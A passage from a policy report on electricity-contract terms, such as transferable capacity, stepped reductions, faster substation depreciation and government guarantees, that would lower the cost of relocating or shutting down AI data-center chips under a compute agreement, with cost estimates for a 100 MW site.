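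The three responses work best together. Inspectors should visit the largest sites first, because those could break the limit soonest. Operators could then move the chips that have to leave in order of cost, as space opens up at the receiving sites, and switch off any chips that inspectors cannot yet check.

### Terms to put in new contracts

Regulators and customers could make these moves cheaper by changing electricity contracts before any agreement exists. The table shows how some possible terms would apply to the 100 MW site.

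| Term | How it would work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable capacity | Any customer with good credit, including a factory, can take over all of the contracted capacity | The new customer; other ratepayers bear the risk that it fails |
| Stepped reductions | After a government order, contracted capacity falls by 10 MW a year, with no notice period | Other ratepayers, unless new customers arrive or data centers pay a premium in advance |
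| Agreed order of reuse | The contract states who is offered the freed capacity first | The operator until someone takes the capacity, then the new user |
| Faster depreciation | The utility recovers the $40 million substation over 14 years instead of 40 | The data center, about $1.9 million more a year |
| Guarantee for receiving sites | Governments cover part of the cost of new capacity if they later change the agreement | Taxpayers |

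*Transferable capacity* would help most, because putting equipment back to use lowers the total cost. For sites that a government has ordered to close, a regulator could lift the transfer limits in GS-5 and AEP Ohio's tariff and require the new customer to post its own collateral.

*Stepped reductions* mainly shift the cost. With nine years left, the 100 MW site would pay about $96 million in minimum charges instead of $159 million, leaving a gap of roughly $64 million. If a regulator estimated a one-in-twenty chance of such an order during the contract, a fair premium would be about $3 million. The premium would be hard to set because nobody has a good estimate of that chance, but agreeing on one in advance would be easier than arguing about the $64 million afterward.

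An *agreed order of reuse* might offer the capacity first to a neighboring receiving site, then to customers who could use the existing substation, and then to everyone else waiting for a connection. Customers who were passed over would wait longer, so the regulator should approve the order publicly. Virginia already has a suitable process. In the ruling that created GS-5, the state's regulator, the Virginia SCC (2025), told Dominion to submit for review its rules for connecting large customers and encouraged it to consider faster connections for sites that are ready, which would include a vacated site with a working substation.

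*Faster depreciation* deals with equipment that outlasts the contract. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* reports an analysis by critics of the decision, who say individual ratepayers would bear 61% of the cost of grid upgrades after the 14-year contracts end. But the order keeps the minimum charges in force for customers that stay longer, so the risk comes mainly from those that leave. Depreciating the substation over 14 years would leave about $26 million to recover after five years, instead of $35 million, and nothing at the end of the contract. The higher charges might drive away some data centers, though the extra $1.9 million a year is small compared with the $24.4 million that the 100 MW site already pays in demand charges.

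Taxpayers should fund only one term, the *guarantee for receiving sites*, because governments would decide whether the agreement changes. Without it, owners might refuse to build the extra capacity, or charge enough rent to recover its cost before the first review conference. Governments could keep the guarantee small by excluding equipment that the owner can resell and requiring receiving sites to fill their existing space first.
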